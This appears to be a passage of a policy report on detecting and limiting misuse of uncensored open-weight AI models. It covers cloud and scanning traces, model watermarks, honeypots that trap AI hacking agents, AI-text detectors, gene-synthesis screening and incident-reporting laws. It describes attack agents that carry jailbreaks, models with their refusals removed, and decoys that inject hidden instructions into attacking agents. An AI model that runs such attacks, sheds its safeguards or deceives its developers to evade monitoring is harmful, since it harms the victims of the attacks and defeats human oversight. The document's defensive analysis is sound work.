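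Developers can learn about misuse indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable closed models, monitor publicly available modified versions, and share warnings with other organisations. For example, if criminals start using a hosted model for a new kind of fraud, others may be doing the same with downloaded models. Such signs can reveal a type of misuse, but not who is responsible or how many people are involved.

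### Cloud providers and chip sellers

Someone can also rent a bare machine and install a model on it. The cloud provider then knows who pays, which machine they use, how long they use it and how much data it sends, but doesn't normally see the requests sent to the model.

Records of memory and computing use can't be used to tell an uncensored model from the original. Removing refusals usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so both versions need the same memory and do almost the same calculations for each word they generate. Writing a fraudulent letter also takes about as much computing as writing an honest one of the same length.

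Very large jobs, such as training a leading model, stand out because few customers rent thousands of chips for weeks. But the private exploit in the earlier cost example needed only four chips for eight hours, which an ordinary company might rent to test a customer-service chatbot.

Customer checks are therefore more useful for investigating a known crime than for discovering one. If police trace an attack to a rented server, the provider may be able to tell them who paid for it. SentinelLABS notes that cloud providers can also disable a machine or revoke a customer's credentials, but that there may be nobody with similar control over a computer in a private home.

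The checks matter most for the largest models, which home computers can't run. But most uncensored models are small enough to run on a laptop or a gaming graphics card. Companies that sell data-centre chips may know their buyers, but a shop learns practically nothing about how a customer will use a gaming card.

Inspecting what customers run would reveal more, but it would expose the data of every business on the service. Checking identities is less intrusive, but it makes it harder for journalists and dissidents, as well as criminals, to rent anonymously.

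### Scanning the internet

To find exposed machines, a scanner contacts large numbers of internet addresses and records which ones reply the way a particular program does. SentinelLABS and Censys used this method to find the 175,108 hosts described earlier. An exposed machine typically gives anyone who asks a list of its models, with their sizes and abilities. About 48% of the hosts listed tool use, such as running code or contacting other software, among their models' abilities.

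Repeated scans also show how consistently a machine stays online. About 5,000 hosts had these abilities and were available 87% of the time on average, which looks more like an ongoing service than a short experiment. The scans can't show whether a service is harmful, because they don't capture other people's requests.

Finding a machine doesn't identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. Even when the network is known, an investigator has only an IP address and usually needs the internet provider's records to get a name.

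Scans intrude fairly little on privacy, since the machines give the same information to everyone. But many owners probably don't know that their machines are exposed, and the standing instructions that some machines reveal could include confidential business details. Scans may be most useful for warning these owners.

### Forums and marketplaces

People who sell tools or need help have to communicate with others, and investigators can read some of what they write. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines communities that make sexual images of people without their consent. It found that members exchange tools, strategies and images across several platforms, and that the more technically skilled tend to gather in particular communities. Watching those communities could therefore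 reveal who supplies a tool and some of the people who use it.

The method works much less well for people who already have what they need. That may be why Lin and colleagues found so few underground listings involving uncensored models, although criminals may also have little interest in these models.

Investigators who collect whole forums will store posts from many people who have broken no law, though this is still a narrower intrusion than monitoring everyone who uses a hosting service.

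### Tracing where a model came from

If investigators obtain a copy of a model from a website or a seized computer, they may be able to work out its origin. The two main methods Casper and colleagues describe are looking for a deliberate mark and comparing the model with others.

#### Watermarks

A model watermark identifies the model itself rather than the text or images it produces. Developers can add one by training the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, or by hiding a faint pattern in its weights.

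In a simplified version of the hidden pattern, the developer secretly assigns +1 or −1 to each of a million weights, then raises the +1 weights by 0.0002 and lowers the −1 weights by the same amount. To test a suspect copy, the developer multiplies each weight by its +1 or −1 and averages the results. The average is about 0.0002 for a marked copy and close to zero for an unmarked model. If the weights typically vary by about 0.02, chance moves the average by only about 0.00002 (0.02 / √1,000,000). The mark is ten times that size, so an unmarked model is extremely unlikely to reach the same average by chance.

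A developer that gives private copies of a model to a few testers could put a different pattern in each to find out whose copy leaked. In an open release, everyone downloads the same file, so a pattern can identify the model but not the person running it.

Casper and colleagues report that some watermarks become undetectable after people compress a model, train it further or merge it with another. Some patterns in the weights last longer but don't survive every combination of changes. Most of the copies that 10a Labs counted were compressed to fit home computers, so a watermark might disappear without anyone meaning to remove it.

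#### Ancestry

Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry without a watermark. Two models trained separately have largely unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. When a model is modified, most of its weights usually stay close to those of its parent. Researchers can test for this similarity statistically to judge whether two models share an origin, and they have reconstructed family trees from weights alone.

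Comparing two models takes little computing, but Casper and colleagues conclude that mapping a whole sharing site isn't practical with current methods. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, so checking every pair would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons. Checking each model against only 100 well-known originals would still take about 290 million, before counting new uploads, which may number thousands a day.

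Current ancestry tests also work less well on merged models, which have several parent models, and on models trained on another model's answers, which may share none of its weights. People can deliberately obscure a model's origin. A successful test shows only that a model descends from Llama, for example. Someone still has to test whether it refuses harmful requests, and neither result shows what anyone has used it for.

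Developers could also use cryptography to prove how they trained a model, for example that they left out certain harmful data. Such proofs currently take far too much computation for large models. They would help honest suppliers earn trust, but someone hiding misuse would have no reason to provide them.

Casper and colleagues found no mention of measures for tracing a model's origin in the technical reports they examined, which covered ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and several image and video generators often used for deepfakes. Some developers may use such measures without reporting them. Tse and colleagues think these measures are still worth having because they make anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators after an incident.

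### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a hosting company has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would then flag 90 malicious users and 1,998 others.

| | Malicious users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
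| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

About 4% of the flagged users are malicious (90 / 2,088). Closing every flagged account would remove 22 innocent customers for each malicious one. Reviewing them all instead, at half an hour each, would take one person about six months.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags much more than catching more of the malicious users. If the detector caught all 100, the share would rise only to 4.8%. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users rather than 2%, the share would rise to about 47%.

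The company could also run a second check on the 2,088 flagged users. If this check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would flag 81 malicious users and about 40 others, so two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 19 malicious users, instead of the 10 missed by the first alone. A second check that used the same evidence would probably repeat many of the first check's mistakes.

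The same detector's flags are much more likely to be correct where misuse is common. In the AI Forensics experiment, about 61% of all requests sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture (0.73 × 0.83). If all of those counted as abuse, a detector with the same error rates would correctly flag about 545 of every 1,000 requests and wrongly flag about 8, so nearly 99% of its flags would be correct. Operators can also block a request without finding out who sent it, and wrongly blocking a request is less serious than wrongly accusing a person.

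### Which users could each method reveal?

The four levels of skill and resources described earlier leave different traces.

| Observation point | Most likely to reveal | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites | Skilled developers and professional teams that publish modified models | People who modify a model only for themselves |
| Hosted models and applications | Ordinary users | Anyone with a suitable machine of their own |
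| Cloud providers | Skilled developers and professional teams, once police have linked a server to a crime | Small jobs that nobody has reported |
| Internet scans | Ordinary users and skilled developers who expose a machine | Machines that don't answer outside requests |
| Forums and marketplaces | Ordinary users looking for tools, and the skilled people who supply them | People who neither buy nor sell |
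| Watermarks and ancestry | The origin of a model, whoever modified it | The person running it |

Well-resourced actors are the hardest to detect at any of these points because they can modify and run even the largest models themselves. They may still use a hosted service for convenience, as the Russian state group suspected in the Ukrainian malware case apparently did.

Ordinary users are much easier to detect when they run models on somebody else's server. If they run a small model on their own computer, they may leave no trace except a download record. The people who publish such models are far fewer and more visible, but many of them have done nothing illegal, and finding them doesn't reveal which of their users have broken the law.

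## What can be detected in attacks, harmful content and purchases?

Someone can run an uncensored model offline, but most serious crimes still require contact with the outside world. A hacker has to connect to somebody's computer, a fraudster has to write to victims, and someone who wants to make a weapon usually has to buy materials. Other people can notice these steps without seeing the model, and they often discover the crime this way. They sometimes establish that AI was involved, but they rarely learn whether the model's safeguards had been removed.

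### Decoy systems

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server, database or password, that defenders set up to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so it produces almost no false alarms, according to a report on detecting AI hackers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). It is harder to tell AI agents apart from the simple automated programs that constantly probe the internet.

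Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a decoy server to detect hacking by AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes two tests. The server shows visitors hidden instructions, which a language model may follow but an ordinary program ignores. It also measures how quickly visitors respond, because AI agents answer much faster than people. In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents.

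Palisade Research's dashboard for the project, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts by December 2025. Fourteen had passed the first test and three had passed both. The fourteen came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than fourteen attackers. By early 2026 the total had exceeded 21 million, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the same counts of agents, fourteen and three.

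That is less than one potential agent per million attempts, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted hacking was equally rare, because the server mostly attracted people scanning for easy targets and could only recognise fully autonomous agents. Hidden instructions may also work less well on newer models. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on agents built with five recent models and found that the agents recognised them as a trick, though many still responded in some way.

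Newer decoys have detected more. The security company NebuSec opened some to the public on 15 November 2026 and verified five sessions with AI agents, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた*. Two came from the ARTEX hacking framework and three from a framework NebuSec could not name.

Amazon runs a far larger network of tens of thousands of decoys, which record about 2 billion interactions a day. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. These attacks targeted AI systems, but the attackers may not have used AI themselves.

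#### What agents give away

Some attack agents reveal their instructions as well as their presence. In the summer of 2026, an agent looking for a free model to run on contacted a decoy that the security company Symantec had disguised as an unprotected AI service. It sent its complete instructions, which included about 74 tools and a jailbreak meant to make a commercial model cooperate (Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026)). The jailbreak suggests that the operators expected to use models that still had their safeguards, but the decoy could not show which model they normally used.

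Amazon's decoys captured similar material from the ARTEX agents that stole access keys in October. The agents' requests contained their working memory, including the names of hundreds of targets, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into every target they listed.

AI agents seem to fall for decoys more often than people do. The security company Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. If those rates applied independently to each decoy, an AI agent would avoid all three of a set of three about 1% of the time (0.215³) and a person about 25% of the time (0.63³). However, Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment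 in which all 120 professional testers interacted with decoys, even when the organisers had warned them. A triggered decoy is therefore good evidence of an intruder, but only weak evidence that the intruder is an AI.

Decoys can detect only those who interact with them, so they cannot reveal a criminal who uses an uncensored model at home to write malware or fraudulent letters.

### Speed and volume

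The timing of an attack can show that an AI agent is probably carrying it out. In one attack on Amazon's decoys, the intruder correctly used an unfamiliar tool for obtaining passwords within 348 milliseconds of reading its description. It then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy.

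Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that Amazon concluded from this, with only moderate confidence, that the intruder was an autonomous agent. Amazon reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing mistake, and that a fixed script could have worked as fast as the intruder but could not have used tools its author had never seen.

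Speed alone is a less reliable sign of an AI agent. In September 2026, AI agents attacked university computers in East Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in one program in about 11 minutes. But they also took about 16 hours to perform 148 actions on a database, or one every six and a half minutes, a pace a person could easily match. On another machine, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations in over six hours, which an ordinary script could have done. Amazon knew that agents were responsible because it had found their server open on the internet.

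### Can a decoy identify the model?

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys to identify the model behind an attack. The attacking agent has to provide information before it can get something valuable, such as a password. Some decoys ask for the name of its model in an ordinary-looking connection request. Others ask for a short piece of writing, such as a record of planned maintenance, which the researchers compare with samples from known models.

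In tests of the decoys on 15 models, the names that the agents gave were correct in 84% to 90% of the attacks, depending on the decoy. Identifying the model from its writing alone worked 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Using the name where possible and the writing otherwise was about 90% accurate.

In a smaller test with six models, the researchers told the agents to give a false name. The share of correct names fell from 95% to 8%, but the model could still be identified from its writing 77% of the time. An attacker can therefore hide a model's name more easily than its writing style.

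None of the 15 models was an uncensored version. Removing a model's refusals probably leaves much of its writing style intact, so the method might identify the original model without showing that anyone had changed it. The method also needs samples of each model's writing. A first small deployment on the internet recorded a real attack by a DeepSeek model outside the 15, which was presumably identified because the agent gave its name.

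Another kind of decoy might help show whether a model has safeguards. The security company Tracebit added text to its decoys to trigger refusals in attacking models. Agents achieved at least one of their goals in 91% of attacks without the text and 15% of attacks with it, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Tracebit has not tested uncensored models, which might be more likely to continue the attack.

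Carrying on after reading the text would still be weak evidence that an agent uses an uncensored model. Suppose that 10% of attacking agents use uncensored models, and that 90% of those carry on, compared with 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 attacking agents, 90 with uncensored models and 135 with ordinary ones would carry on, so only 40% of those that carried on would be using an uncensored model.

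### Traces in malware and on servers

Malware that queries a model while it runs has to contain instructions for the model and a way to reach it, which is how investigators identified the model in the Ukrainian case described earlier. Malware that a model wrote in advance doesn't need either, and Sophos has found that its origin is often impossible to prove.

The best evidence usually comes from the attacker's own machines. Google found a server that its operator had left open to the internet, along with the instruction and memory files of AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the server soon held a control panel for more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

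Another exposed server belonged to an operation that turned newly published software fixes into attacks without human help. It was connected to several leading commercial models and to local ones (Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026)). This is direct evidence that an attacker used local models, but it is unclear from the public account which model wrote which attack or whether anyone had removed its safeguards.

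Finds like these depend on the attacker's carelessness, so they probably reveal least about the people who hide their use most carefully.

Investigators can also lose the evidence when they write up a case. Security teams commonly classify attacks with a catalogue of techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. Anthropic matched all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to the catalogue, but found no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack and changes its plans along the way. An analyst who recognised such an agent could record each technique it used but would have no standard way to record the agent itself.

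### AI-written text

Programs that detect AI-written text look for statistical patterns, such as word choices common in language models' output. Early ones made many mistakes. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It withdrew the detector six months later because of its low accuracy. Seven detectors tested in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of English essays by non-native speakers.

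The best detectors have since improved greatly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector it tested made almost no mistakes on medium-length and long passages. But fraudulent messages are often much shorter, which leaves a detector less text to analyze, and a criminal may edit the text before sending it.

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one message can still help to estimate how common AI-written messages are. If it catches a share t of AI-written texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and it flags a share s of a large collection, then the AI-written share is:

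a = (s − f) / (t − f)

Suppose OpenAI's old detector, which flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text, flagged 14.1% of a million scam emails. The estimated share written by AI would be 30% ((0.141 − 0.09) / (0.26 − 0.09)), even though nobody could say with confidence which emails those were. The method depends on knowing the detector's error rates for that kind of text. If it really flagged 11% of human-written scams instead of 9%, the estimate would fall to about 21%.

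Barracuda, an email security company, and university researchers analysed malicious emails and estimated that AI was writing 51% of spam by April 2025. The figure was 14% for emails that impersonate a manager or supplier to get a payment. The researchers treated emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written. Such estimates show how much scammers use AI to write, but not whether they use a hosted chatbot or an uncensored model on their own computers.

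#### Missing watermarks

A watermark in a text can sometimes identify the service that produced it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest checking for Google's SynthID watermark in text that attacking agents write.

The absence of a watermark reveals very little. Suppose criminals use AI to write 500 of 1,000 scam letters, and 200 of those 500 carry a watermark that survives editing. AI wrote 300 of the 800 letters without a watermark, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that AI wrote a given letter from 50% to about 38%. It also wouldn't show whether a model's safeguards had been removed, since the letter could come from an uncensored model, a closed service that doesn't add watermarks, or a person.

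### Newly generated abuse images

Online services find many child sexual abuse images by matching them against databases of known ones. Software calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, for each image. Some kinds of hash stay nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly alters the image, so a service can recognise copies without anyone reviewing them again.

A newly generated image isn't in the database, so matching will miss it the first time someone shares it. Services can recognise copies once an analyst finds the image and adds it. But an offender with an image generator can keep producing new images, and each needs its own entry.

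Services can also use classifiers, which judge what an image shows and so can find new images. They make more mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a false accusation over a family photograph, so analysts have to review what the software flags. Analysts may also struggle to tell whether an image shows a real child, and police could spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist or overlook a real victim.

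Neither matching nor classifiers work on images that never leave the offender's computer. Even when someone shares an image, a match or a classifier's decision doesn't identify the image generator.

### DNA orders and chemicals

Some dangerous projects require materials that the buyer can't easily make. A supplier can screen orders for these materials without knowing whether the customer used a model, so screening works equally well against people who used open-weight models, closed models or textbooks.

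Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. They can also check whether the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to order the sequence. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both and say they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening was still voluntary in most countries in 2025. In the United States, a 2024 framework tied screening to federal research funding, and an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised.

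Membership also doesn't guarantee that screening works. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless by themselves, but the result shows that many suppliers' checks were weak.

AI could make screening harder by helping people design proteins that work like known toxins but have unfamiliar sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025, *Science*) found that screening software missed many such designs. After its developers improved it, the software caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers assessed the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would have been dangerous.

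Detecting suspicious chemical purchases depends largely on sellers recognising them. European Union law requires companies and online marketplaces that sell certain ingredients of explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Many of these chemicals also have ordinary uses in farming, cleaning or industry, so the seller has to judge whether the customer's explanation makes sense. A report could stop an attack at an early stage, but it would rarely mention an AI model. Screening purchases can't help with crimes that require no unusual materials, such as fraud and most hacking.

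### Victims, police and offenders

Victims can report harm that no technical system has detected. They usually know little about the tools involved, but they sometimes know the offender. A teenager who finds a fake nude image of herself may suspect a particular classmate, and police can then examine that classmate's phone.

Tip lines collect such reports, but changes in who reports can distort their totals. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it collected to train AI. Most of the increase in reports therefore came from one company searching its own data, not from people making more images.

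A seized computer is the best source of evidence about the model itself. If the computer still holds the model's files, investigators can compare their hashes with those of public copies and may identify the exact version, including an uncensored one. Saved conversations or prompts could link the model to a crime, since possession alone doesn't show what someone used it for. In the Wisconsin case described earlier, US prosecutors said the man's laptop contained evidence of the prompts he had used. But police normally search a computer only when they already have a suspect, and they may be unable to read an encrypted one.

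Surveys can reach people the police don't know about. In 2025, Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, published a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About 6% said that someone had made a fake nude image of them, and 2% admitted to making such images of others. That 2% is about 24 people, too few to show reliably which tools offenders use. The true share may be higher, because people have good reason to deny making such images, even in an anonymous survey.

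Interviews with convicted offenders could provide more detail, such as why someone chose a local model and whether a closed model had refused to help. But like court records, interviews would cover only people who were caught. Some offenders may also exaggerate AI's role to seem less responsible.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it detects | How soon | Can it tell an uncensored model from a closed one? | Main error |
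|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy systems | Intruders, and sometimes AI agents | Within seconds of contact | Rarely, though some can suggest which model it is | Misses attackers who never touch a decoy |
| Speed and pattern of actions | Automated attacks, and sometimes AI agents | During the attack or soon after | No | Confuses agents with scripts, and misses slow agents |
| Attackers' exposed servers | Tools, instructions and sometimes models | Days to months | Sometimes | Finds mostly careless attackers |
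| Text detectors | Text that AI probably wrote | Seconds, once someone has the text | No | Less reliable on short or edited messages |
| Population-level estimates | The AI-written share of many texts | Weeks to months | No | Wrong if the assumed error rates are wrong |
| Watermarks | Output from services that add them | Seconds | A watermark can identify a service, but its absence reveals little | Misses unmarked and edited output |
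| Image matching | Copies of known abuse images | Seconds after someone shares one | No | Misses new images |
| DNA and chemical screening | Suspicious orders | Before delivery | No | Misses orders from suppliers with weak checks |
| Victim reports and tip lines | Harm that people notice | Hours to years | Rarely | Many victims don't report, and reporting habits change |
| Seized devices | Model files and saved requests | Usually months after the crime | Often, if police can read the files | Covers only people who are already suspects |
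| Surveys and interviews | Misuse that people admit to | Months to years | Only if people know and tell the truth | People lie, and few offenders take part |

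## What can developers and governments do about misuse they cannot see?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents. These laws would rarely reveal the misuse of an uncensored model at home, because the company that trained the model is the one that must report, and it usually doesn't know about the misuse. Measures that don't depend on detecting the misuse are more promising. Developers can take some of these measures before they publish a model, and other measures can reduce the harm afterwards.

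### Who has to report what

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

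Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their unauthorised modification or theft
- death or injury resulting from a loss of control over a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

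New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has nearly the same definitions but a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

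The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can give smaller models the same label. The Commission's *General FAQ* says developers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026.

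A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for this, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the limits are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

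### A stranger with a modified model

Suppose a stranger downloads an open-weight model that is large enough for all three laws to apply, removes its safeguards and uses it at home to commit a crime. The table shows when the original developer would have to report the crime if it learned of the model's role.

| The stranger's crime | California and New York | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats 100 pensioners out of $5,000 each | No duty | Within 15 days, if this counts as serious harm to property |
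| Poisons one person, who dies | Unclear | Within 10 days |
| Directs a cyberattack that costs $2 billion but injures nobody | Probably no duty, because a person directed it | Within 5 days, or 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Seriously injures 60 people with a biological weapon, using the model's expert-level help | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies |

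The state laws cover deaths that result from "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights, so it is unclear whether they apply to open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to modify has arguably authorised the change, unless its licence forbids it. The wording fits a stolen closed model better.

The developer would probably never learn of the fraud or its model's role in it, so it would have nothing to report, even in the EU.

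The stranger has no duty to report under the state laws, which apply only to those who train a frontier model. In the EU, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives a fixed threshold for systemic-risk models, a third of 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations, roughly 1/800,000 of the fixed threshold.

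The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and a court could decide that removing safeguards changes a model's risk enough to make the modifier responsible. Even then, someone who is hiding a crime is unlikely to report it to the AI Office.

Open-weight developers have the same reporting duties as closed ones. The EU exempts some openly released models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Model-sharing sites have no duty to report under these rules unless they also develop such a model, though other laws may apply. For example, American online services must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but they don't have to search for it.

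Most uncensored models in circulation are also too small to be covered by any of these laws. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 family, would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a sixth of the EU's threshold and less than a fiftieth of California's. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to.

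A developer can still learn more about this misuse than it does by default. The EU code suggests monitoring public forums, software repositories and known malware, reading police reports, and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. From an alert like the FBI's on the ARTEX attacks, a developer could learn that criminals use its model, though not who they are.

### Testing the model a stranger could make

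Before releasing a model, developers can measure what it could do without its safeguards. OpenAI's tests of deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b, described above, are an early example. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests show only the minimum harm a model could do, and that testing altered versions gives a better estimate of the maximum. They consider these tests necessary before any open release of a frontier model, and want developers to repeat them after a material change, such as giving the model new tools.

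Their framework sorts models into three zones. A model belongs in the green zone only if its uncensored versions would also be acceptably safe, and developers can then publish its weights freely. Yellow means a restricted or gradual release, and red means no release until the developer has reassessed the model.

Developers that follow the EU code must compare the risks a model poses with its safeguards in place to those it poses when its abilities are fully drawn out. They must also generally give independent testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards. These requirements are close to what OpenAI did, but they add outside scrutiny.

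Practice elsewhere has been uneven. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that Meta had published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. That was in July 2025, before the EU could enforce its rules. Anthropic later tested an altered copy of GLM-5.3, but Z.ai had already published the weights, so the result could be used to warn defenders but not to change the release.

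A reassuring test result can also become outdated if someone later finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities or connects it to tools that didn't exist at the time.

### Filtering dangerous material from training data

If a test shows that an altered model would be dangerous, the developer could try to keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full collection and others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

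The filter first searched each document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers and similar texts. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a second check. A small AI classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The researchers also tested a stricter version that removed every document the word search flagged.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The whole run lasted about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, which would cost about $8,600 at the rental price of $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier.

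The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, but no worse on unrelated subjects. Attempts to teach them the missing material largely failed, even with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as 2,000 long books. Less than a tenth as much text was enough to defeat safeguards added after training. An ordinary user would struggle to put the knowledge back, although a well-resourced laboratory might manage it.

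These results come from small models, and the standard test used to measure them asks about harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the questions correctly, while guessing would get a quarter right. Casper and colleagues note that larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, might need much more extensive filtering. They also report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

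Filtering takes away a convenient source of dangerous knowledge, but a filtered model can still use information that a determined person supplies, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplying dangerous information with further training.

Filtering training data also removes harmless material. In the final phase of training, the word search alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the word search followed by the classifier removed 5.0%. The classifier therefore judged nearly half of the flagged documents safe to keep. Some of what the word search alone removed might have been useful to biologists.

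Filtering is better suited to preventing biological misuse than most other kinds. Hacking a network and defending it require much of the same knowledge, and fraud requires little that a filter could remove. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole areas of science or engineering, and poorly for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also keep control of a model for longer by delaying the release of its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, selected security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety tests.

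The extra testing took two weeks. The delay didn't prevent uncensored copies, which appeared within days of the weights' release, but it may have given partners time to find and fix some software flaws before attackers had the model. Two weeks would be far too short to prepare for a biological threat, since a vaccine can take years.

A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for longer before releasing its weights. This would let the developer see how people try to misuse the model, but the most careful offenders would probably wait for the weights. A developer could also limit downloads to approved researchers. This would preserve much of the research value of an open release, but one leaked copy could undo the restriction.

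### Reducing the harm after release

Once a model's weights are public, defenders can still make crimes less likely to succeed. The clearest example is installing software fixes sooner. As described earlier, a small version of GLM-5.3 turned public information about two flaws into a working attack in eight hours. Attackers that fast have about 13.7 days to exploit a flaw if a company takes 14 days to install the fix, but only about 1.7 days if it takes two. Hurried updates can break other software, so companies need staff to test them, and small firms often have none.

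Screening DNA orders, described earlier, would help more if governments made it compulsory, so that customers couldn't simply choose a supplier that doesn't check.

Victims can also get help before anyone identifies the model. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, and a website can remove a fake nude image. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires many online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal limits how far an image spreads, but it doesn't help victims whose images circulate in private chats.

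#### Shared incident databases

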